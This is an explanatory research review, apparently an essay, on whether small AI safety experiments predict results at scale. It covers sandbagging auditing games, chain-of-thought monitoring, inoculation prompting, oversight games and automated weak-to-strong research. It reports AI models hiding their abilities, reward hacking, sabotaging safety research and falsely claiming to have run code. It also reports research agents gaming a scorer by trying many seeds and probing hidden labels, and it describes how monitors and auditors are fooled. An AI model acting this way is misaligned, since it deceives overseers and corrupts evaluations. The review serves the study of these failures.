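Gradients seem to have helped where the other tools did not because their scores depended more on whether the model's rule used a fact than on which fact it was. In one scenario, about buying a car, Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from the identity of the fact (colour or brand, for instance) and how much from whether the rule used it. For the logit lens, the identity of the fact explained 47% of the variation, and its role in the rule added only 2%. For RelP,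 the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly detected that the model had read about the car's colour, which every model had, but an auditor needs to know whether the colour affected the decision.

An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying to build a better auditing method for the suite. It tested 78 variants, but the best improved on RelP by only one or two points. It found better ways to combine and present the evidence, but no new source of information.

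The suite is also limited because its models are small, its ten facts are clearly labelled, and the evaluator could not choose which cases to see. Wang and colleagues retrained some of the models and found that the logit lens result depends partly on how the models were made.

### Models that underperform on purpose

An auditor has to find hidden behaviours without flagging models that have none. Neither AuditBench nor *Pando* tests for false alarms of this kind, because every model in them has something to find. A game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with other researchers in 2025 did include models with nothing to find. It tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model conceals its true abilities in a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which precautions a model needs, so a model that sandbags might be released with too few.

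In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and a second team had to identify which were sandbagging, without knowing how the first team had made them. The sandbagging models performed better when given a secret password, which showed that they were underperforming and still had the ability. The first team could also give harmless models odd habits that might arouse suspicion. To win, the second team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one.

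The teams began with a trial game on simple models, in which the first team made only a token effort to win. The final game used harder models and had two phases. In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception. In the second, they could also train the models.

| Game | Time allowed | Sandbagging models caught | Harmless models wrongly accused |
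|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2, with moderate suspicion of the other | 0 of 3 |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, second phase | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The auditors thus classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second. Declaring all five harmless would have been right three times. That answer would be useless for safety because it would miss both harmful models, but the comparison shows how much false alarms lowered the auditors' accuracy. With only five models, one correct verdict is not clear evidence that the auditors did worse than chance, because coin flips would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

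The auditors were also confident in their mistakes. After the first phase, they wrote that the only model fit for release was Cedar, which was one of the two sandbaggers. They put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, but Yew was a copy of the small model they had been given as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. They had expected a bigger model to be more capable and became suspicious when Yew was not. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities because the rules rewarded high confidence.

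Prompting for better performance misled the auditors most, because harmless models often improved as much as those underperforming on purpose, sometimes in response to irrelevant text. By reading transcripts, the auditors had spotted obvious deliberate mistakes in the trial game, but in the final game they found nothing suspicious in Cedar's. The deception probes did better, giving Cedar consistently high scores. But they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the auditors did not trust them enough to act on the scores.

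Auditors have done much better in other auditing games. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four teams discovered it. But Marks and colleagues did not include decoys designed to provoke false accusations, so the result is little evidence of how the teams would have judged an innocent model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include innocent models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two innocent ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so they were more like the models in the trial game than those in the final.

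These games differ in the behaviour sought, the tools and the people, so concealment may not fully explain the different results. The institute's own trial and final games are more closely comparable. The auditors had four times as long in the first phase of the final game as in the trial, and more tools, but did considerably worse.

### One correct demonstration

Training produced the most useful result of the sandbagging game. For each test, the auditors took one transcript in which a stronger model solved a problem correctly and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, exceeding those it got with its password, and the auditors raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

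They ran out of time to do the same for Oak, the other sandbagger, on the hacking exercises where it underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, Oak improved by about 35 points. A single demonstration of the relevant test therefore restored full performance in both models.

Restoring a model's performance is easier than proving that it was sandbagging, because harmless models can improve too. One harmless model gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which left the auditors still convinced that it was sandbagging. In noughts and crosses, nearly every model improved greatly after training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. The size of the gain is also a poor guide to how much a model was holding back. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points.

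False alarms of this kind hardly matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because an improvement is useful whatever caused it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on a test's own tasks to remove any sandbagging. But the training has to match the test. Demonstrations from other tests improved Cedar, which underperformed broadly. They did not improve Oak on the hacking exercises. For open-ended work such as research, perhaps nobody can supply a correct demonstration.

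Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, which might adapt to resist the training. But the artificial setup could also have made detection harder. The first team trained underperformance directly into its models, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have caught them. The two games together involved only ten models and one team of auditors, so the results show ways detection can fail, but not how often it would.

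A later method tries to use training to detect other hidden behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small random share of the weights available for training. The method assumes that a model that already has the behaviour, but only in rare circumstances, needs less change to show it everywhere than a model without it.

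They first made five pairs of models, each with one model that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard black-box attacks could not distinguish the misbehaving models from their partners, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. These seven were relatively clear cases, because Kane and colleagues had selected models by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour.

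The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. One version of Alibaba's Qwen sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of its weights trained, the model made this false claim at 64% of the rate it reached with all of them trained. The rate for two behaviours it was not known to have was zero.

However, the auditor has to suspect the right behaviour before starting, and the AuditBench agent often failed at that step. The share of weights also has to be right, because neither model learns anything if it is too small, and both learn the behaviour equally well if it is too large. A share of 3% to 10% worked best for most of the five pairs, but one pair needed 10% to 50%. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit. Its success on models that resist prompting therefore does not show that it would improve on the 58.0%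 that a helper and raw text completion achieved in AuditBench.

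## When do small tests understate a method, or predict it correctly?

A small test can also make a method look worse than it is. The task may be too easy to involve what the method depends on, or a simple baseline may already do so well that the method can't improve on it. Other small tests have predicted results at scale quite well, so discounting every toy result by the same amount would be a mistake.

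### Models that leave out the hint

Most leading models now reason in ordinary language, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this text is a simple black-box way to look for bad behaviour, but it works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Several studies in 2025 suggested that it often does not.

Anthropic's version of the test used multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered wrongly. The researchers asked each question again with a clue to the right answer. If the model now answered correctly, they assumed it had used the clue and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the clue. It did 60% of the time when the clue was an expert's opinion, and 0% of the time when the clue was code that appeared to grade the answer.

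METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, an August 2025 report from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduced these results but found two problems with the test. One is that a model can guess the right answer. METR gave the same model 198 hard science questions twice, with no clue either time. The model got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. Anthropic's test would count lucky answers like these as cases where the model used a clue without saying so.

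The other problem was that the clues were too easy. A model that reads "the answer is A" can use the clue without writing anything down. But a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so it does better on a long calculation if it writes out the intermediate steps. When it needs those steps, the text has to contain some information about them.

METR therefore replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems whose answers are whole numbers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how often each of three models could solve a clue if it had to reply immediately. A clue required written reasoning if the model could solve it this way at most 1% of the time. The models could solve all three clues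 taken from Anthropic this way at least 99% of the time.

In 21,272 runs where the clue required written reasoning, METR found three in which a model plausibly left out both its reasoning steps and the fact that it was using the clue. In those three, the model may have solved the problem without the clue.

METR's standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. A model that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, without saying that a clue told it to, passes METR's standard but fails Anthropic's. By the stricter standard, models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues, so part of the improvement comes from changing the definition. METR's standard seems better for monitoring, because a monitor needs to see what the model is doing but doesn't need the model to say that it used a clue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also criticises tests that look only for a mention of the hint,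 arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it and that a model can mention a hint that did not influence it.

METR then tested detection directly by giving OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asking whether the model had really solved the problem. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the clue was trivial, it caught 99%. So the reasoning was informative on easy clues too, which checking only whether it mentioned the clue had missed.

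*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores monitors by multiplying these two rates. METR's detector would score 0.955 on that measure, and a monitor that always raised an alarm would score 0. False alarms still matter when bad behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaved in one run in 1,000 and the detector performed as it did here, only about 2.5% of its alarms would be real.

METR's test was also artificial. The models ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed them to use clues, which may have made them mention clues more often. The models also could not solve the problems in the runs with clues, but could sometimes solve those in the runs without. A monitor in real use could not rely on this difference.

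The result covers only some bad behaviour. METR expects written reasoning to be a poor guide to simple behaviours, such as flattering a user or letting an applicant's race affect the assessment of a CV. Anthropic's easy clues may be the more relevant test for those behaviours. That test understates the method only for claims about behaviour that takes planning or calculation.

### The same pattern in eleven models

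Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar effect of difficulty in 2025, but tested only Gemini models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated their experiment on 11 models from six families. Each model received questions that it could usually answer, with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The simple hint gave that option directly. A complex hint might give it as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is then 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to C.

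With simple hints, the models chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that option with no hint. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points. The effect therefore went in the same direction in every model, but its size varied greatly.

Dhoot points out that a model may ignore a complex hint because it cannot decode the hint or because it is not inclined to use it. METR's experiment helps here because its models used the complex clues when instructed to, and nearly always wrote out their reasoning.

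Difficulty also depends on the model. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not, so a test that requires written reasoning today may not require it of a later model. However, Dhoot found that models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to, and they mentioned the hint more than 70% of the time in every combination of model and task. This helps monitoring, though later training could probably remove unneeded reasoning more easily than reasoning the model depends on.

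Other studies suggest that readable reasoning is not a fixed property of a method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on a clue from a "Stanford professor", while Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary chat model, scored 43.9%.

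### What a tie shows

A good method can also look ordinary when the baseline already scores near the maximum. Suppose researchers compare a new detector with a word counter on 100 questions and call the result a tie if the scores are within five points. Before the test, a reader gives the detector a 30% chance of being a real improvement. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the two methods make errors independently.

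| | Easy test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the word counter | 98% | 60% |
| True accuracy of the detector, if it is a real improvement | 99.5% | 80% |
| True accuracy of the detector, if it is not | 98% | 60% |
| Chance of a tie if it is a real improvement | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of a tie if it is not | 99% | 57% |
| Likelihood ratio of a tie | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Belief after a tie, starting from 30% | 30% | 1% |

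On the easy test, a tie is almost certain whether or not the detector is better, so it is almost no evidence either way. Concluding from a tie that "the new method adds nothing" is the same mistake as being impressed by the detector's 99%. On the harder test, a tie is strong evidence against the detector.

A tie between sparse autoencoders and the linear probe would have been just as uninformative in DeepMind's test, because the probe was almost perfect. But if the real task is equally easy, a tie is still useful, because it means the developer should use whichever method is cheaper.

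### Inoculation prompting

Some methods have also had roughly the same effect at scale as on toy tasks. One is inoculation prompting, which is used when training data teach a useful behaviour together with an unwanted one. The researcher adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits. When the inoculation sentence "You always speak in Spanish" began each training prompt, the model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals.

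Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The usual training rule shows why this could work. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of the training text, and $s$ the raw score from which it computes that probability. Training pushes the score up at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial s} = 1 - p .$$

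The push is 0.95 when a Spanish word has a probability of 0.05, but only 0.1 if the instruction has already raised that probability to 0.9.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. The second experiment tried to prevent side effects of training on insecure code, and a similarly worded prompt that did not mention the code's flaws did not help. These results suggest that the method depends on what the prompt means, not merely on a difference between the training and test prompts.

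Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested it on code that cheats its tests, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It worked in all four settings, and much better than irrelevant instructions did. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording could have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

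These were all small experiments in which models imitated fixed examples. Anthropic then tried the method in reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also became misaligned more broadly, and sabotaged safety research, for instance. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that, of the remedies Anthropic tested, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable most reliably prevented this broader misalignment. The model still cheated, but did not become misaligned in other ways. The result therefore held on more realistic tasks and in a different kind of training.

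Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Uninoculated models became more misaligned as they learned to cheat, while inoculated models scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models cheated almost every time while an inoculation prompt was present in training, and almost never once the researchers removed it.

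The UK AI Security Institute had a less encouraging result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's experiment with open models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation. But cheating had not made their models very misaligned. In the setting where they tried inoculation, the worst models misbehaved in only 4.0% to 6.4% of tests on average. That left little for a remedy to remove, so this is another tie that doesn't show whether inoculation works. A reader raised this in the discussion under their post, and the reply was that low rates and wide error bars did make it hard to say much.

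### The limits carried over too

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it was harmless or meant the opposite. The misbehavior was less common, but did not disappear, when the training data came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Both are probably true of Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

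Later work found similar results. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a variant that uses an invented word as the inoculation and finds that mentioning a "quarantine" environment raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts that bring the behaviour back also tend to put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This is only a correlation, from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that inoculation makes a behaviour less likely by default without removing it.

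The first small tests already showed signs of this. Tan and colleagues noticed that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still make it broadly misaligned. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request. Researchers who gave these side results as much weight as the main one would have had a fairly accurate picture of the method. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so we still don't know how much of the problem exists in models trained the way Anthropic trained its own.

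Jose and Stastny tried another remedy that looked good on a simple test and then failed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model's answers endorsed cheating, even in debates and under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36.

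Another set of documents linked cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and it did make models that learned to cheat reason that way more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. Asking the model about its beliefs did not distinguish the set that worked from the one that failed.

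### Making a small model fail like a large one

A toy model can reproduce a failure that seems specific to large models. Teams training large language models had found that training sometimes became unstable, even with settings that caused no trouble in smaller models. Because studying this at full size was very expensive, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) looked for the same failures in small models by raising the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

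Two known failures appeared. In one, the scores that determine how much each token draws on the others grow too large. The model turns these scores $s_i$ into weights by the formula

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

If two tokens' scores differ by 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. If the scores differ by 10, one token gets more than 99.99% of the weight and the other has almost no effect. In the second failure, the scores for the next word can drift far from the logarithms of their probabilities, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

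The remedies that had worked in large models worked equally well in the small ones. In two cases, tracking how activations and gradients changed with model size also made it possible to predict an instability before it occurred. Testing small models only at the usual learning rate would have suggested that no remedy was necessary. The higher rate made the test hard enough to reveal the need for one without using larger models.

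### How far do findings generalise?

Steinhardt (2022), in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, argues that a change in quantity can produce unexpected changes in kind, which seems to limit what small experiments can predict. But Steinhardt also thinks that empirical findings often generalise surprisingly far if people think carefully about which generalisation to draw. For example, researchers discovered in 2013 that small changes to an input can fool a neural network, and Steinhardt knew of no later network that was immune. Adversarial training also remained the main partial remedy.

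Steinhardt's other main example is the phage group, biologists who chose to study viruses that infect bacteria because they were the simplest system they could find. The group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, which became a foundation of genetic engineering, although sceptics had thought viruses were too simple to teach them much about complex organisms. One might object that living things share ancestors and neural networks do not. Steinhardt replies that shared ancestry did not make the success obvious beforehand, since bacteria and people also differ in many ways.

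A better objection is that biologists could examine the organisms they ultimately cared about. Golechha and colleagues point out that alignment researchers cannot, because the dangerous models they want to understand do not exist yet. A visitor from another planet who had studied only bacteria might conclude that people reproduce by splitting in two. The visitor would be right about bacteria, but could not tell from bacteria alone which observations also applied to people.

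This objection seems right about models very different from today's, and Steinhardt accepts that measurements would be unreliable if an AI much smarter than people deliberately distorted them. It is weaker for the next generation of models, because researchers can soon check their predictions on them. Dhoot did this for written reasoning, and Anthropic did something similar when it moved inoculation to production tasks. Even then, the direction of an effect may carry over better than its size, as it did when researchers moved adversarial training from digits to photographs.

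The toy experiments that predicted correctly also contained the process that produced the result at scale. METR's hard clues required the models to calculate, as a complicated plan would. A high learning rate gave small models the same runaway scores that had disrupted large ones. The case is less certain for inoculation, because its mechanism is still a hypothesis, but training on Spanish answers and training on cheating code both change a model most where it predicts the text least well. Jose and Stastny's questions about belief, by contrast, tested the model's answers about cheating, but the claim was about what it would learn from cheating.

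Steinhardt notes that the mechanism behind a successful generalisation is often obvious only in hindsight. That applies to these cases, which we know about because they worked. They show that a small test can predict behaviour at scale, but they are too few and too biased towards successes to show how often this happens.

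## What must a small test have to predict behaviour at scale?

A small test predicts behaviour at scale if the methods that do best on it also do best in the setting the claim is about. Researchers can measure this by running the same methods in both settings. People who train language models have done this thoroughly, while safety researchers have mostly checked one or two methods at a time. These results and the failures of earlier tests suggest what a small test needs, although some of the requirements conflict.

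### Measuring prediction

Suppose researchers rank several methods on a small test and again at scale. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of methods in which the winner on the small test also wins at scale:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs with the same winner in both settings}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Kendall's tau, a kind of rank correlation, expresses the same agreement as the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. If there are no ties,

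$$\tau = D - (1 - D) = 2D - 1 ,$$

so a decision accuracy of 80% equals a rank correlation of 0.6.

Neither number shows how a method's performance changes as the task gets harder. Researchers can see this by tracking the method's margin over the trivial baseline at each level of difficulty. This invented example gives the percentage of right answers at four levels.

| Difficulty | Trivial baseline | Method A | Method B | Headroom closed by A | Headroom closed by B |
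|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 97 | 92 | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 78 | 83 | 84 | 23% | 27% |
| 3 | 64 | 67 | 74 | 8% | 28% |
| 4 | 50 | 51 | 64 | 2% | 28% |

A's margin shrinks from 7 points to 1, while B's grows from 2 to 14. If level 4 is the real setting, someone who tests only at level 1 will pick the wrong method. Decision accuracy between the two levels is still 67%, because both methods beat the baseline at both levels and only the ranking of A and B, the one that matters, reverses. Someone who also tests at level 2 will see A's margin falling and B's rising, which is a reason to doubt A.

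Margins in points can also mislead, because no method can beat the baseline by more than 10 points at level 1. The last two columns therefore divide each margin by the headroom, which is the most a method could gain over the baseline at that level. B gains about the same share of the headroom from level 2 onwards, so its margin grows there because the headroom grows. A succeeded only at the easiest level.

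### Choosing training data with small models

Developers of language models can't afford to train a large model on every collection of text they might use, so they often train small models and choose the collection that produces the best one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text and scored them on ten multiple-choice tests.

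Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which collection would be better for the billion-parameter models in about 80% of pairs. Training compute in this project grew with the square of model size, so each small model needed roughly 2% as much as a large one. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight kinds of scaling law, which extrapolate each collection's results from several small sizes, but none gave better decisions for the same compute. This is a little surprising, because only a trend can show that one collection will overtake another. The fitted trends often crossed, but real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

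Some tests predicted much better than others. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, ranked the collections reliably using about a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly better than guessing unless the predictions came from partly trained billion-parameter models.

Two programming tests were too hard for the small models, so ranking by the number of correct programs was also close to guessing. When the researchers ranked by the probability that a model assigned to the correct program, decision accuracy rose to about 80%. That probability can differ between models even when none of them ever writes a correct program. A very hard test can therefore be useful if its scoring detects partial progress.

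### Signal and noise

Is there a way to tell in advance which tests will predict well? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared 30 benchmarks on two quantities. Signal is the gap between the best and the worst model. Noise is how much one model's score moves between the last few checkpoints of its training. The ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar{m}}{s \,/\, \bar{c}} ,$$

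where $m_j$ is the final score of model $j$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average over models, while $s$ and $\bar{c}$ are the standard deviation and average of one model's last checkpoints. If models score between 40% and 46%, and a model's score typically moves by half a point, the ratio is about 12.

The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone correlated little with decision accuracy, so a test on which scores differ widely may still predict badly if those scores are also noisy.

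Adding questions does not always help. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave 2.6% better decision accuracy than the whole test. Heineman and colleagues suspect that a low ratio indicates poor questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This overlap is weak support, because MMLU has 57 subjects and chance alone would give about seven.

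Finer scoring helped here as well, but a new score can make a small test predict better by changing what it predicts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, ranking small models by how many they solved predicted the order of the large ones 51% of the time. Ranking them by the probability they gave the correct solution raised this to 90%. However, this study calculates decision accuracy using the same score at both sizes, so the 90% is for predicting which large model gives correct solutions a higher probability, not which one solves more problems. In *DataDecide*, where the target was the share of correct answers, probabilities hardly helped with mathematics.

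Safety researchers could calculate a similar ratio before paying for a large experiment by running several methods on the toy environment, repeating each with different random seeds, and comparing the spread between methods with the spread between repeats. If the toy environment is easy, all the methods score near the maximum, so their scores differ little however many questions it has.

In these studies, the small and large models answered the same questions, and even the largest models in *DataDecide* were tiny by commercial standards. The 80% figure is some evidence about whether results hold when models become more capable, but not about whether they hold when tests become more realistic.

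### Oversight as a contest

Safety researchers rarely have 25 methods to rank, but they can measure trends. Scalable oversight is the attempt to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and its success should depend on whether supervisors or their opponents gain more as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer and an adversary:

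- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge has to choose between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company, and a third model narrates what happens.

Each model received one rating as overseer, $E_G$, and another as adversary, $E_H$, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

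$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}} ,$$

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with general ability, which they took from a public chatbot leaderboard. They expected ratings to stay low and flat among very weak models, rise steadily among stronger ones, and level off among the strongest, which have nothing left to gain. A simple counting game showed all three phases, with the best models reaching the perfect strategy. Methods tested in a toy environment end up on the upper plateau if the environment is easy and on the lower one if it is too hard.

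In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved with ability while adversaries hardly did. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the adversaries improved faster. A researcher who had studied only Debate would have been optimistic about overseeing stronger models, and one who had studied only Backdoor Code would have been worried.

The reason a trend rises also matters. In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at hiding one. Their advantage may stop growing once every model can write a working backdoor, so extrapolating the trend could overstate the danger.

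The researchers also calculated how well oversight works in stages, where each model supervises a slightly stronger one that then supervises the next. Suppose both ratings rise one point for every point of general ability, and a model's rating as adversary is 400 points below its rating as overseer. An overseer then wins 50% of the time against an adversary 400 points more able. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Splitting the same gap into four stages lowers the chance that all succeed to 52%, because there are more stages that can fail.

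With the best number of stages, the estimated chance of overseeing a model 400 points more able was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's figure is far above the others but close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four figures also assume that the fitted lines continue without a plateau. They are untested predictions, and do not yet show that small games predict real oversight.

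### From a small test to Claude

A more direct check comes from research at Anthropic on training a strong model when only a weak model can supply the labels. The usual measure is the share of the gap that the strong student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}} .$$

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine Claude agents working in parallel. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, while the agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days.

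The researchers then tried one of the agents' better ideas, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method corrects doubtful labels partly by checking how strongly the student already leans towards one of the replies. On production data, those leanings were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they prompted the model poorly, since they only had it choose between the letters A and B. One idea in one configuration is not much evidence about the agents' other ideas, but the result shows how a method can depend on a feature of the toy environment that is missing from the target.

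The 0.97 may also be somewhat inflated because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

On mathematics and coding tasks, the agents found shortcuts that worked even on out-of-distribution questions. For instance, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right, for both old and new problems. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new questions.

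A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave the agents a more demanding target. They worked on ten problems, such as flattery and deception, each with three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of the share of headroom closed on each benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents never saw the test questions.

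The resulting methods also worked on a hidden benchmark and on larger models, but the result did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise. The larger models were only 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, a much smaller step than the one to Sonnet 4.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent improved its data by repeatedly auditing the large model itself, so the result shows that such a search can work at that size, not that success on a small model would have predicted it. Anthropic adds that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

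### Benchmark scores and real work

Benchmarks can fail to predict real use even when many are combined. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single capability index, and it also tries models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 of these work tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both averaged 65% on the work tasks.

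With only 11 tasks, the equal averages may partly be chance. But a high index score did not guarantee good work. In a round with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems instead of people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. The preference for easy grading is probably the most relevant to toy environments for safety testing, since researchers use them mainly because the answers are known.

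### Headroom and a ladder of difficulty

A test is diagnostic if methods that work at scale are much more likely to pass it than methods that don't. It must leave room to improve on the strongest simple baseline, or good and bad methods will score alike, as they did when a word counter sorted harmful requests almost perfectly. Researchers can check for this room by putting about as much effort into tuning the baseline as the new method. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this, the apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders disappeared. Room for improvement is not sufficient, though. The weak-to-strong test had plenty, but the idea that did well on it made no measurable difference to Sonnet 4.

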